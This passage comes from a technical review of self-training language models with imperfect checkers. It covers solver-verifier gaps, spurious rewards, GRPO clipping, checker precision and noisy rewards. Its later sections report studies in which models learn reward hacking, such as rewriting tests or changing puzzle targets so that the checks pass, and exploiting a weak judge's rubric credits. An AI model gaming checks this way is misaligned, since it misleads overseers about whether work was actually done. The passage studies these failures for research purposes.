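| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues had expected the result on factual questions. Checking who won an election takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a second look adds little. It is more surprising that only the largest models had a useful gap on sudoku, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The researchers suspect that most models saw plenty of mathematical checking in pre-training but very little checking of sudoku grids.

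The 7B model solves about one sudoku puzzle in fifty, so the failure on sudoku comes from the checker. A short program could identify the correct solutions without error, but the model could not do so by judging its own answers. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, a particular model may be unable to check it.

The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and training on school word problems. It fell at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7B model became more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to find a right answer at least once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones instead.

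### Where the improvement comes from

A model can improve by training on its own ratings, which is surprising because it gets no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* explains the improvement as sharpening. A language model is often better at recognising a good response than at producing one, so a user could get better responses by generating many each time and keeping the one that the model rates highest, but that takes a lot of compute. Sharpening does this search during training instead. It concentrates probability on the responses that the model would have picked, so that a single sample later is about as good.

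The paper proves that fine-tuning on the selected responses is minimax optimal (no other method has a better worst case) as long as the starting model has enough coverage. Coverage means that the model already gives good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. A response with a probability of one in a billion, for example, is out of practical reach. Reinforcement learning can get around this condition by exploring as it trains. In both cases, self-improvement makes the model more likely to give responses that it rates highly, so it gets better at a task only where those ratings are correct.

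Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the same idea into a pair of equations. They measure the model's ability as a solver by its uncertainty about its own responses, $U_s$, where lower is better. Its ability as a verifier, $U_v$, is its uncertainty about the best of several responses, which it picks by discarding those it scores badly and keeping the one it is most sure of. Training lowers both:

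$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s - U_v) - b$$

The gap between the solver and the verifier drives the improvement. Because the researchers assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the solver catches up with the verifier, the gap shrinks and progress levels off exponentially. Suppose $U_s$ starts at 1.0 and $U_v$ at 0.6, with $\alpha$ twice $\beta$ and $b$ equal to zero. Both end at 0.2. With a weaker verifier that starts at 0.8, both end at 0.6. Starting with a better verifier therefore produces a better solver.

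Sun and colleagues chose these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. The curves fit their training runs well and are consistent with the early saturation in *Mind the Gap*. But uncertainty is a risky proxy for ability, because a model can be confidently wrong.

One of their results counts against the premise about early acceptances. In both the theory and the experiments, a limited amount of outside help with verification improved the final model about equally no matter when they added it. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory, which could hardly have shown that timing matters because it tracks two averages and cannot represent a particular mistake becoming entrenched.

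### What the learner never samples

Filtering can only keep or discard attempts the learner has already made. In the formula for the reweighted model, an output with zero probability stays at zero whatever its weight. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect in practice. If a learner finds the right solution once in 1,000 attempts on average, 128 attempts will contain no right solution about 88% of the time, and even a perfect checker will have nothing to accept.

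However, the outputs a learner can sample may change from round to round. In STaR, training on selected short sums made the model more likely to produce its first correct long sum, although selection itself did not create that sum.

A loop may stall because the checker is poor or because the model doesn't produce good attempts, and people disagree about which limit matters more. The blogger harsimony (2022), in *Bootstrapping Language Models*, argued that the quality of the filter sets the upper limit on performance, because progress stops once the filter rates all the outputs as equally good. In a reply, the writer Gwern called this a narrow view and asked where new information comes from. A Go program can generate as much information as it needs by playing, because the rules determine the result of every game, but a language model that saw hardly any French in pre-training can't work out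 the genders of French nouns by reasoning. Self-training might bring out a skill that the model already has but rarely uses, though Gwern called this "a trick that only works once."

harsimony replied that in self-play the opponent is the filter. Against an opponent who moves at random, a learner soon wins every game, and winning no longer distinguishes good play from better play. The two views are closer than they look, because the result of a game both selects moves and adds information from outside the learner. Without such a source, the gap that Song and colleagues measured was nearly gone after two or three rounds, much as Gwern had predicted.

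### Random rewards

According to the filtering formula, a checker with a $J$ of zero gives no gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found what looks like a counterexample. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and a series of increasingly bad rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the changes after 300 steps:

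| What earned the reward | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt asks | +13.8 |

The coin toss has a $J$ of zero. Rewarding wrong answers makes $J$ negative, because it accepts some failures and no successes. Yet both produced most of the gain that correct rewards did. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the answers the coin toss rewarded were right, most of those it penalised were right too. A majority of right answers among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain the coin toss's gain.

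The effect mostly failed to transfer to other model families. Spurious rewards left Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models about the same or made them worse, while correct rewards still clearly improved the OLMo models. The effect was also much weaker on new problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 examination, written after all the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

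Shao and colleagues found that a habit of writing code explains part of the difference between models. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to over 95%, and accuracy rose with it. The researchers got much of the same effect without training by making every answer begin with a sentence saying it would use Python, which raised accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt improved the Qwen model's score by 19.4%, according to the team's web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

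The code habit is only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the Qwen model gained as much on MATH-500 as before. One OLMo model was right 21% of the time when it wrote code and 40% when it didn't. Rewarding wrong answers had harmed this model, but it gained 5.5 points once the reward also excluded answers with code. In that case, the useful signal came from the ban on code, and the rewarded answers were still wrong.

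### Memorised answers and awkward prompts

The Qwen models may also have seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer set. The Qwen model did so for 20% of the 2024 examination problems but none from 2025, which fits the much smaller effect of spurious rewards on the 2025 examination.

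If a model has memorised answers but doesn't always produce them, any training that makes it more consistent could raise its score. Wu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which the model could not have memorised. Rewards for accuracy produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon ruined performance. With accurate rewards, the Qwen model did better on average than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so it had learned to do more than consistently repeat the original's best answers.

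This is good evidence that selection gives training its direction, but it doesn't prove that memorisation explains all of the MATH-500 result. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The accurate reward in this experiment was also a score between 0 and 1 that rose as the model's answer got closer to the correct one, which is more informative than marking answers right or wrong. Wu and colleagues used this score because the correct answers had so many decimals that the model almost never matched them exactly.

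*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for the mechanism that retrieves memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it cannot independently show that memory caused the improvement.

Part of the gain may only reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they wrapped questions in the official chat format, which this model had not learned to use. Much of its apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

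### The dispute over clipping

Random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, which the revised abstract of Shao and colleagues, from February 2026, attributes to clipping, the cap that GRPO puts on each update. With the usual settings, a token's probability cannot be pushed up further once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, or down further once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Random pushes up and down cancel on average within this band, but outside it only pushes back towards the old value take effect.

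Wu and colleagues compare two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.5 and a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and training pushes it back from both edges. The second has a probability of 0.85, which would put the upper edge of its band at 1.02. No probability can reach that, so training can push the token back only from the lower edge, which makes it more likely. Over many updates, the tokens that the model already strongly prefers become even more likely.

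Shao and colleagues tested this by turning off clipping in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards gave no robust improvement over 650 steps, though the runs were very unstable and some did improve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same training settings. In their runs, the Qwen model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. In their view, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied but teaches it nothing useful.

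The ratio of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the larger part is noise, which tends to cancel over many steps, while a small, steady push accumulates. If the noise behaves like a random walk, a steady push one-seventeenth its size would match it after about 17², or roughly 290, steps, which is about the length of the runs in the table above. The true ratio could be higher, in which case this would take longer. Their unclipped runs that improved are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. Those runs may have improved because the model starts from such an awkward state that many random changes help, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

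Chen and colleagues also doubt that memorisation explains the gains, because random rewards also helped a stronger, distilled version of Llama, which had been trained on another model's outputs. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen. But they report that both the original Llama model and the model that taught the distilled version show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation remains a possible explanation.

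Chen and colleagues theorize that random rewards do less harm to strong models. If $c$ out of $G$ attempts are correct, accurate rewards give the correct attempts a total advantage of $c(G-c)/G$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With 16 attempts, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards remove all of this advantage on average. A strong model therefore loses less, which may explain why its accuracy fluctuates less. But the average advantage left for correct attempts is zero for every model, so the theory does not explain why accuracy goes up.

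It is still unclear how much of the 21.4 points comes from memorised answers, from the chat format or from a real shift towards a better method, and whether clipping is necessary for any of it. A cleaner test would give random rewards to several strong models, with and without clipping, and score them on problems written after their training data ended.

In all these explanations, the gain comes from something the model had already learned, since a random reward carries no information about which answers are right. Training without a checker can therefore still push a model in a particular direction, but that direction depends on the model's existing habits. Random rewards helped a Qwen model that often wrote useful code and may have remembered the answers, but they did little for most other models. This makes results on Qwen models hard to interpret, including those from nearly all the training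 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new method on several model families, with a random reward as a control.

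## Why the first rounds depend on the checker most

A new learner fails at nearly everything it tries, so if the checker wrongly accepts even a small share of those failures, they can outnumber all the successes. This makes the first rounds difficult for almost any checker.

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. That is a far better record than the language-model judge that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500, which accepted a third of the wrong answers. Its precision still depends heavily on the base success rate:

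| Base success rate | Accepted successes per 1,000 attempts | Accepted failures per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 60% | 570 | 20 | 97% |

$J$ is 0.9 in every row. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even if the test is accurate.

A better checker helps most in the top row, where the learner succeeds 1% of the time. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision from 16% to 49% for that learner, but only from 97% to 99% for one that succeeds 60% of the time. Accepting every success, instead of 95% of them, would raise the weaker learner's precision only from 16% to 17%. When a checker misses some successes, the learner mainly needs more attempts to collect the same number of them. More attempts can't make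 up for false positives, because accepted failures increase in the same proportion as accepted successes.

Success rates this low are common on individual problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematical problems, many of which were solved only rarely. If a learner solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the checker in the table would have a precision below 2% on it.

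Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect with real unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of different strengths write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. They accepted the programs that passed the original tests, then ran the accepted ones on much larger sets of tests. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. They call this share the false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

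Stroebl and colleagues infer that training sets built by sampling until an output passes the checker will contain wrong examples, and that the gains from training on them are probably limited unless the model is strong or the checker is very accurate. They experimented with choosing outputs rather than training on them, so the inference still needs to be tested in training.

### Rare successes in small groups

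GRPO usually compares attempts in small groups. With a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains at least one real success with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. Each attempt has a 4.95% chance of being a failure that the checker accepts, so the group contains at least one false positive with probability $1 - 0.9505^8$, or about 33%.

In about 61% of groups, the checker accepts nothing, so they give GRPO no training signal. In about 7%, it accepts at least one real success. In the remaining 31%, every accepted attempt is wrong. So four out of five of the groups that produce a training signal reward only wrong attempts. When a group has only one accepted attempt, that attempt also gets the highest possible score, so a rare mistake by the checker is reinforced as strongly as a rare success. If the learner succeeded 60% of the time, only about one group in 2,700 would reward only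 wrong attempts.

These figures assume the checker's errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between errors on eight attempts at the same problem, though some of that may only reflect the problem's difficulty. With clustering, fewer than a third of groups would contain a false positive, but those groups would tend to contain several. The average group would still have 0.4 false positives and 0.08 real successes.

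Even with a perfect checker, learning starts slowly if the learner rarely succeeds. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO as a gradual shift of probability between right and wrong answers. Without checker errors, a learner with success rate $p$ improves at a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which is about 127 times slower at 1% success than at 50%. A learner that never succeeds at a task doesn't improve at all, much like STaR when it failed to start with GPT-2.

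### Repeated filtering

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. A learner that succeeds 1% of the time has odds of 1 to 99. Filtering keeps a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so it multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR. If the learner then imitates the accepted attempts exactly, its new success rate is the precision of the last round:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

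The checker in the table multiplies the odds of success by 19 each round. Starting from 1%, the learner would reach 16% after one round, 78% after two and 99% after three. A checker that accepts 80% of successes and 40% of failures only doubles the odds. With that checker, the same learner would reach 2%, 4% and 7% after the first three rounds, and would not pass 50% until the seventh, when it would reach 56%.

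$J$ is a poor guide to progress under this rule. The weaker checker has a $J$ of 0.4, as does a checker that accepts 42% of successes and 2% of failures. But the second multiplies the odds by 21, though it rejects more than half of the successes. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers advise developers to put precision first and others to maximise $J$. The disagreement may come partly from the training method. The advice to maximise $J$ comes from an analysis of GRPO, while the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters more for filtered fine-tuning with plenty of attempts.

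Under the rule, the first round matters no more than any other. Suppose a developer can use the good checker for only one round and must use the weak one for three others. The odds rise by a factor of 19 × 2 × 2 × 2 whichever round gets the good checker, and the learner finishes at 61%. Sun and colleagues got a similar result when they varied the timing of outside help with verification. If early rounds do matter more, it must be because real training departs from the rule's assumptions.

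The most seriously wrong assumption is that the checker's errors are unrelated to an attempt's content. Suppose the 5% of failures that the good checker accepts all share one flaw, which it never catches. The first round still takes the learner from 1% to 16%, but every remaining failure now has the flaw. In the second round, the checker accepts all of these failures and 95% of the successes, so the success rate slips to 15%. Further rounds would slowly lower it. With the same checker, a learner that started at 60% would reach 97% after the first round and slip to about 96% after the second. The flaw does far more damage when successes are rare, because the first round sets the ratio of successes to undetected failures, and the same checker can't improve it later.

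The rule also assumes that the model exactly imitates the examples it trains on. In real training, learning from one task also changes what the model does on others. This can help, as when training on short sums helped STaR's model learn longer ones, but it can also spread a bad habit.

Finally, it assumes unlimited samples. Collecting 1,000 accepted attempts at a 1% success rate would take about 17,000 attempts, and only about 160 of those accepted would be correct. If those 160 came from a few tasks, the learner would get no correct examples for the rest. Chance also matters with small groups. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a rare trait can disappear from a small population by luck.

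### How starting conditions persist

GRPO tends to favour whichever correct method starts with the highest probability. In Rad and colleagues' model, the learner chooses among several right and wrong ways to answer a question, each with its own probability. If the checker is better than chance, the wrong methods gradually disappear. Among the correct methods, one's share grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all their shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first method grows and the other two shrink, even though all three earn the same reward. The learner uses the leading method more often, so training reinforces it more often, and it eventually replaces the others.

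This result is about correct methods, but GRPO distinguishes right methods from wrong ones only by their reward. A wrong method that the checker always accepts should therefore behave like a correct one in this model, and win if it starts ahead. The result also depends on how the model represents an update. In another version of the analysis, where each step maximises reward minus a KL penalty, equally rewarded methods keep their relative shares, as they would under exact imitation.

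In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how a few bad examples at the start affect later training. The task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model can edit two Python files, one containing the puzzle and a blank for the answer, the other containing a test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The reward comes from the test, apart from a small part for formatting. A separate program measures true success by comparing the answer with the original puzzle, but its results are not used in training.

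The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it couldn't solve the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on this seed set before starting GRPO.

Gupta and Joshi had already run GRPO on eight models without seed data, and two of them learned to cheat. They gave the seed set to the other six, which all started GRPO with almost no cheating. At their peak, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on 80% to 90% of their attempts, and their true success collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Gupta and Joshi count this as two of six models learning to cheat, which is more careful than the paper's abstract, where 1% contamination is described as enough for models to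 learn to cheat.

The best evidence that the starting data mattered is a run in which Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats, fewer than 200 examples, from the seed set and repeated GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B. The model could still edit the test and earn the reward by cheating, but cheating stayed near zero for the whole run. True success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition they tried.

The seeds may also have influenced how the models cheated. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat without seeds, always changed the target instead. The two models also differ in size, which could explain the difference.

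The habit also spread to other tasks. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B problems from HumanEval with some of the tests visible. Before any training, a language-model monitor flagged 3% of the programs that passed those tests as cheating, for example by copying expected outputs into the code. After training on the seed data and with GRPO, it flagged 38%.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the seed set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share, though it reached that rate sooner when the share was larger. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45% to 52% with the other two. Without any seed data, Qwen2.5-3B had cheated about 60% of the time, so a seed set that was 95% correct seems to have protected it, perhaps by teaching it to solve more puzzles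 properly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also found that models turn to a loophole when real successes are scarce, and that easier problems prevented this in one of the two models they studied.

These early effects are not permanent. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected cheating, the seeded Qwen2.5-7B cheated less than 20% of the time and its true success recovered. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports an experiment on the same puzzle in which 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. A model trained only on the test's verdict quickly learned to exploit it. A model that also received a training signal from the demonstrations hardly cheated and did nearly as well as one trained on true success. Both remedies added information that the test's verdict lacked, and more rounds with the same verdict alone would probably not have worked.

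### Scarce successes and convincing failures

A better learner leaves the checker fewer mistakes to catch, but those mistakes can be much harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges had no reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

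These figures, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, compare two different models rather than one model at two stages of training, so they are only indirect evidence about a training run. But nearly every judge showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often made visible errors or contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers looked sound.

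The judges' ability to recognise correct answers depended more on the problem's difficulty. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they could reject a right answer because their own was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. This makes the first rounds worse still, because a judge is most likely to reject the few successes on hard tasks. If the true-positive rate in the opening example fell from 95% to 51%, precision at a 1% success rate would fall from 16% to 9%.

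Early in training, correct answers are so scarce that even a useful judge accepts mostly wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepts 32% of the weak learner's wrong answers and 83% of the strong learner's. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If the weak learner succeeds 5% of the time, filtering nearly triples the odds of success, but only 13% of the accepted answers are right. Once the learner is strong enough to succeed 80% of the time, 81% of the accepted answers are right, which is barely better than without filtering, because the judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

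The HumanEval results show both effects. The original tests accepted a much larger share of GPT-4's wrong programs than of CodeGen's, but their precision was still slightly higher for GPT-4 because it wrote far fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4's mistakes had been as easy to catch as CodeGen's, the precision would have been about 97% instead of 86%.

Filtering may therefore help most when the model is neither very weak nor very strong. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers to 181 fairly easy mathematical problems, and weak to medium models gained the most. With filtering, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5.

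*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions. During training, a language model judged each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models judged the same answers, but only to measure progress. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

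With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

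The weaker judge's mistakes are a more likely cause of the rise than the order of learning, because the stronger judge used the same criteria and its errors did not increase. In science, most of the weaker judge's new credits were wrong even at the first measurement. The order of learning could still explain part of the rise. If a model satisfies the easy criteria first, the remaining ones may be harder to meet and to judge.

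GPT-4o-mini was also a weaker judge from the start than the usual figures suggest. Gupta and Joshi quote error rates of 10.3% and 6.8% for it on medical criteria. These are evidently shares of all judgements, because they add up to 100% with the 82.9% on which it agreed with the panel. False positives should instead be divided by the number of criteria not met, and false negatives by the number met, which would give higher rates. Whatever those numbers are, $J$ is at most about 0.66, compared with the 0.83 obtained by subtracting the quoted rates from 1.

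*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that learners begin to exploit this kind of judge late in training, and that a score taken only at the end of a run can miss the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues started with a model already trained to follow instructions, so successes were probably less scarce than for a learner that succeeds 1% of the time. If a learner starts with almost no ability, the loop could have too few successes in its first rounds and, if it gets through them, too many failures that look like successes later.

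## What a weak checker does to training

A weak checker may only slow training down, or it may leave the model far worse than before. The outcome depends less on the checker's error rates than on whether the model can discover how to trigger a wrong acceptance. Random errors have no trigger to discover, so they are the simplest case and have the best-developed theory.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues worked out how GRPO changes a model's success on a single task when the checker errs at random. Let $b$ be the share of attempts that are bad, meaning wrong. Training changes $b$ through its log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$:

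1. On average, a correct attempt earns $J$ more reward than a bad one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the average scores differ by $J/\sigma$.
2. Each attempt moves $z$ by its score times the slope of its own log-probability, which is $1-b$ for a bad attempt and $-b$ for a correct one. Averaging over all attempts gives a change in $z$ proportional to $-b(1-b)J/\sigma$.
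3. A small change in $z$ changes $b$ by $b(1-b)$ times as much.

With $\eta$ for the learning rate, this gives

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $b$ rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, $b$ shrinks towards zero, even if $J$ is only 0.05. If $J$ is negative, $b$ grows until every attempt is bad. If $J$ is zero, $b$ changes only by chance. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result, since training with any positive $J$ ends in the same place.

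They also estimate that a checker with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. That is about right for a learner that succeeds half the time. For a learner that mostly fails, the kind of error matters much more, because it changes $\sigma$. Their equation gives these slowdowns, compared with a perfect checker, for three checkers that all have a $J$ of 0.5:

| Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Slowdown at 50% success | Slowdown at 1% success |
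|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 25% | 2 times | 9 times |
| 0% | 50% | 1.7 times | 10 times |

If a checker accepts many failures, the rewards vary a lot even when the learner hardly ever succeeds. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which is then large, so a rare success gets only a small score. False positives therefore make the first rounds very slow, even in a theory where random errors never change where training ends up.

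Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They treated the verdict of a full set of tests as correct and flipped it at random, independently for each attempt. The table shows how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

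| $J$ | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 also fit the equation, which predicts that at a success rate of 12.8%, the checker without false positives initially learns about 2.3 times as fast as the other. Rad and colleagues link this difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that can't be the reason, because in their own analysis a checker that never rejects correct work finishes *faster*.

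The experiment is weaker evidence about where the runs would end up. The noisier runs were still behind after 1,410 steps, which could mean either that they were learning more slowly or that their best achievable performance was lower. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final outcome. The fall at a $J$ of −0.1 was also much steeper than expected for such a small value. One possible cause is that the failing model wrote longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit. Correct answers among these would count as extra false negatives and push $J$ down further.

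### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

In some experiments, noisy rewards appear to do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. If the model had learned each question separately, it would have got worse at those 40%. Presumably it improved because sound reasoning helps on all the questions and was rewarded on 60% of them. When the researchers reversed half of the rewards, which makes $J$ zero, the model failed to learn.

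Other models may tolerate fewer reversed rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. $J$ was still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

How the noise is spread also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained models on programming tasks and reversed the verdicts for whole groups of attempts. With up to 15% of groups reversed, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without noise. But reversing 10% of *individual* verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, although $J$ was higher (0.8, compared with 0.7). GRPO's scoring could explain this. If all eight attempts in a group fail, reversing the group gives eight equal rewards, so every score is still zero. If 10% of individual verdicts are reversed, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight failures passes, and then the model learns to imitate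 a failure.

Zhu and Kang studied a more harmful kind of noise, in which they replaced correct reference answers with a model's wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi say these came from the model being trained, but Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, say they came from another model. Replacing 10% of the references lowered the average score on five mathematical benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. After training, the model was also less likely than before to find a right answer in several attempts.

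This noise is worse than random flips because a wrong reference rewards the same wrong answer every time, whereas random flips reward it on one occasion and penalise it on the next. In this case, the model is also already inclined to give that wrong answer. Replacing every reference did not cause a complete collapse, which is odd because $J$ should then be negative. Part of the reason is that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references turned out to be right. The model's existing habits may also have helped, as they did when Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for wrong answers.

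El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that even purely random errors can lower the final result. Their model of GRPO includes a KL penalty, so training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model, and a noisier reward pulls less. If the learner starts with a success rate of $p_0$, its final success rate $p^*$ satisfies

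$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right)$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the end of training.

Suppose a learner starts at 20% and $\beta$ is 1. With a perfect checker, it ends at about 68%. With a checker that rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 25% of incorrect ones, it ends at about 41%, and more training doesn't help. This doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues, who proved their result without a KL penalty and also found a compromise endpoint once they added one. But the theorem guarantees only some loss, which can be tiny. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the learner would end above 99.9% with either checker.

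Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments. Some of this loss may come from the set-up, because the runs had a fixed length, which would make slower learning look like a loss, and left out GRPO's clipping. In a short test with clipping restored, the noisy run scored about 6 points higher. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping should make no difference as long as each update is small, so real training evidently differs from the theory here.

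*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner and colleagues) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive* (Zhu and Kang) conflict less than their titles suggest. A capable model with enough training can tolerate a lot of random noise, but the same amount can lower scores by many points when the model is weaker, the run is short or the KL penalty is strong. Errors that always favour the same wrong answer are a different problem.

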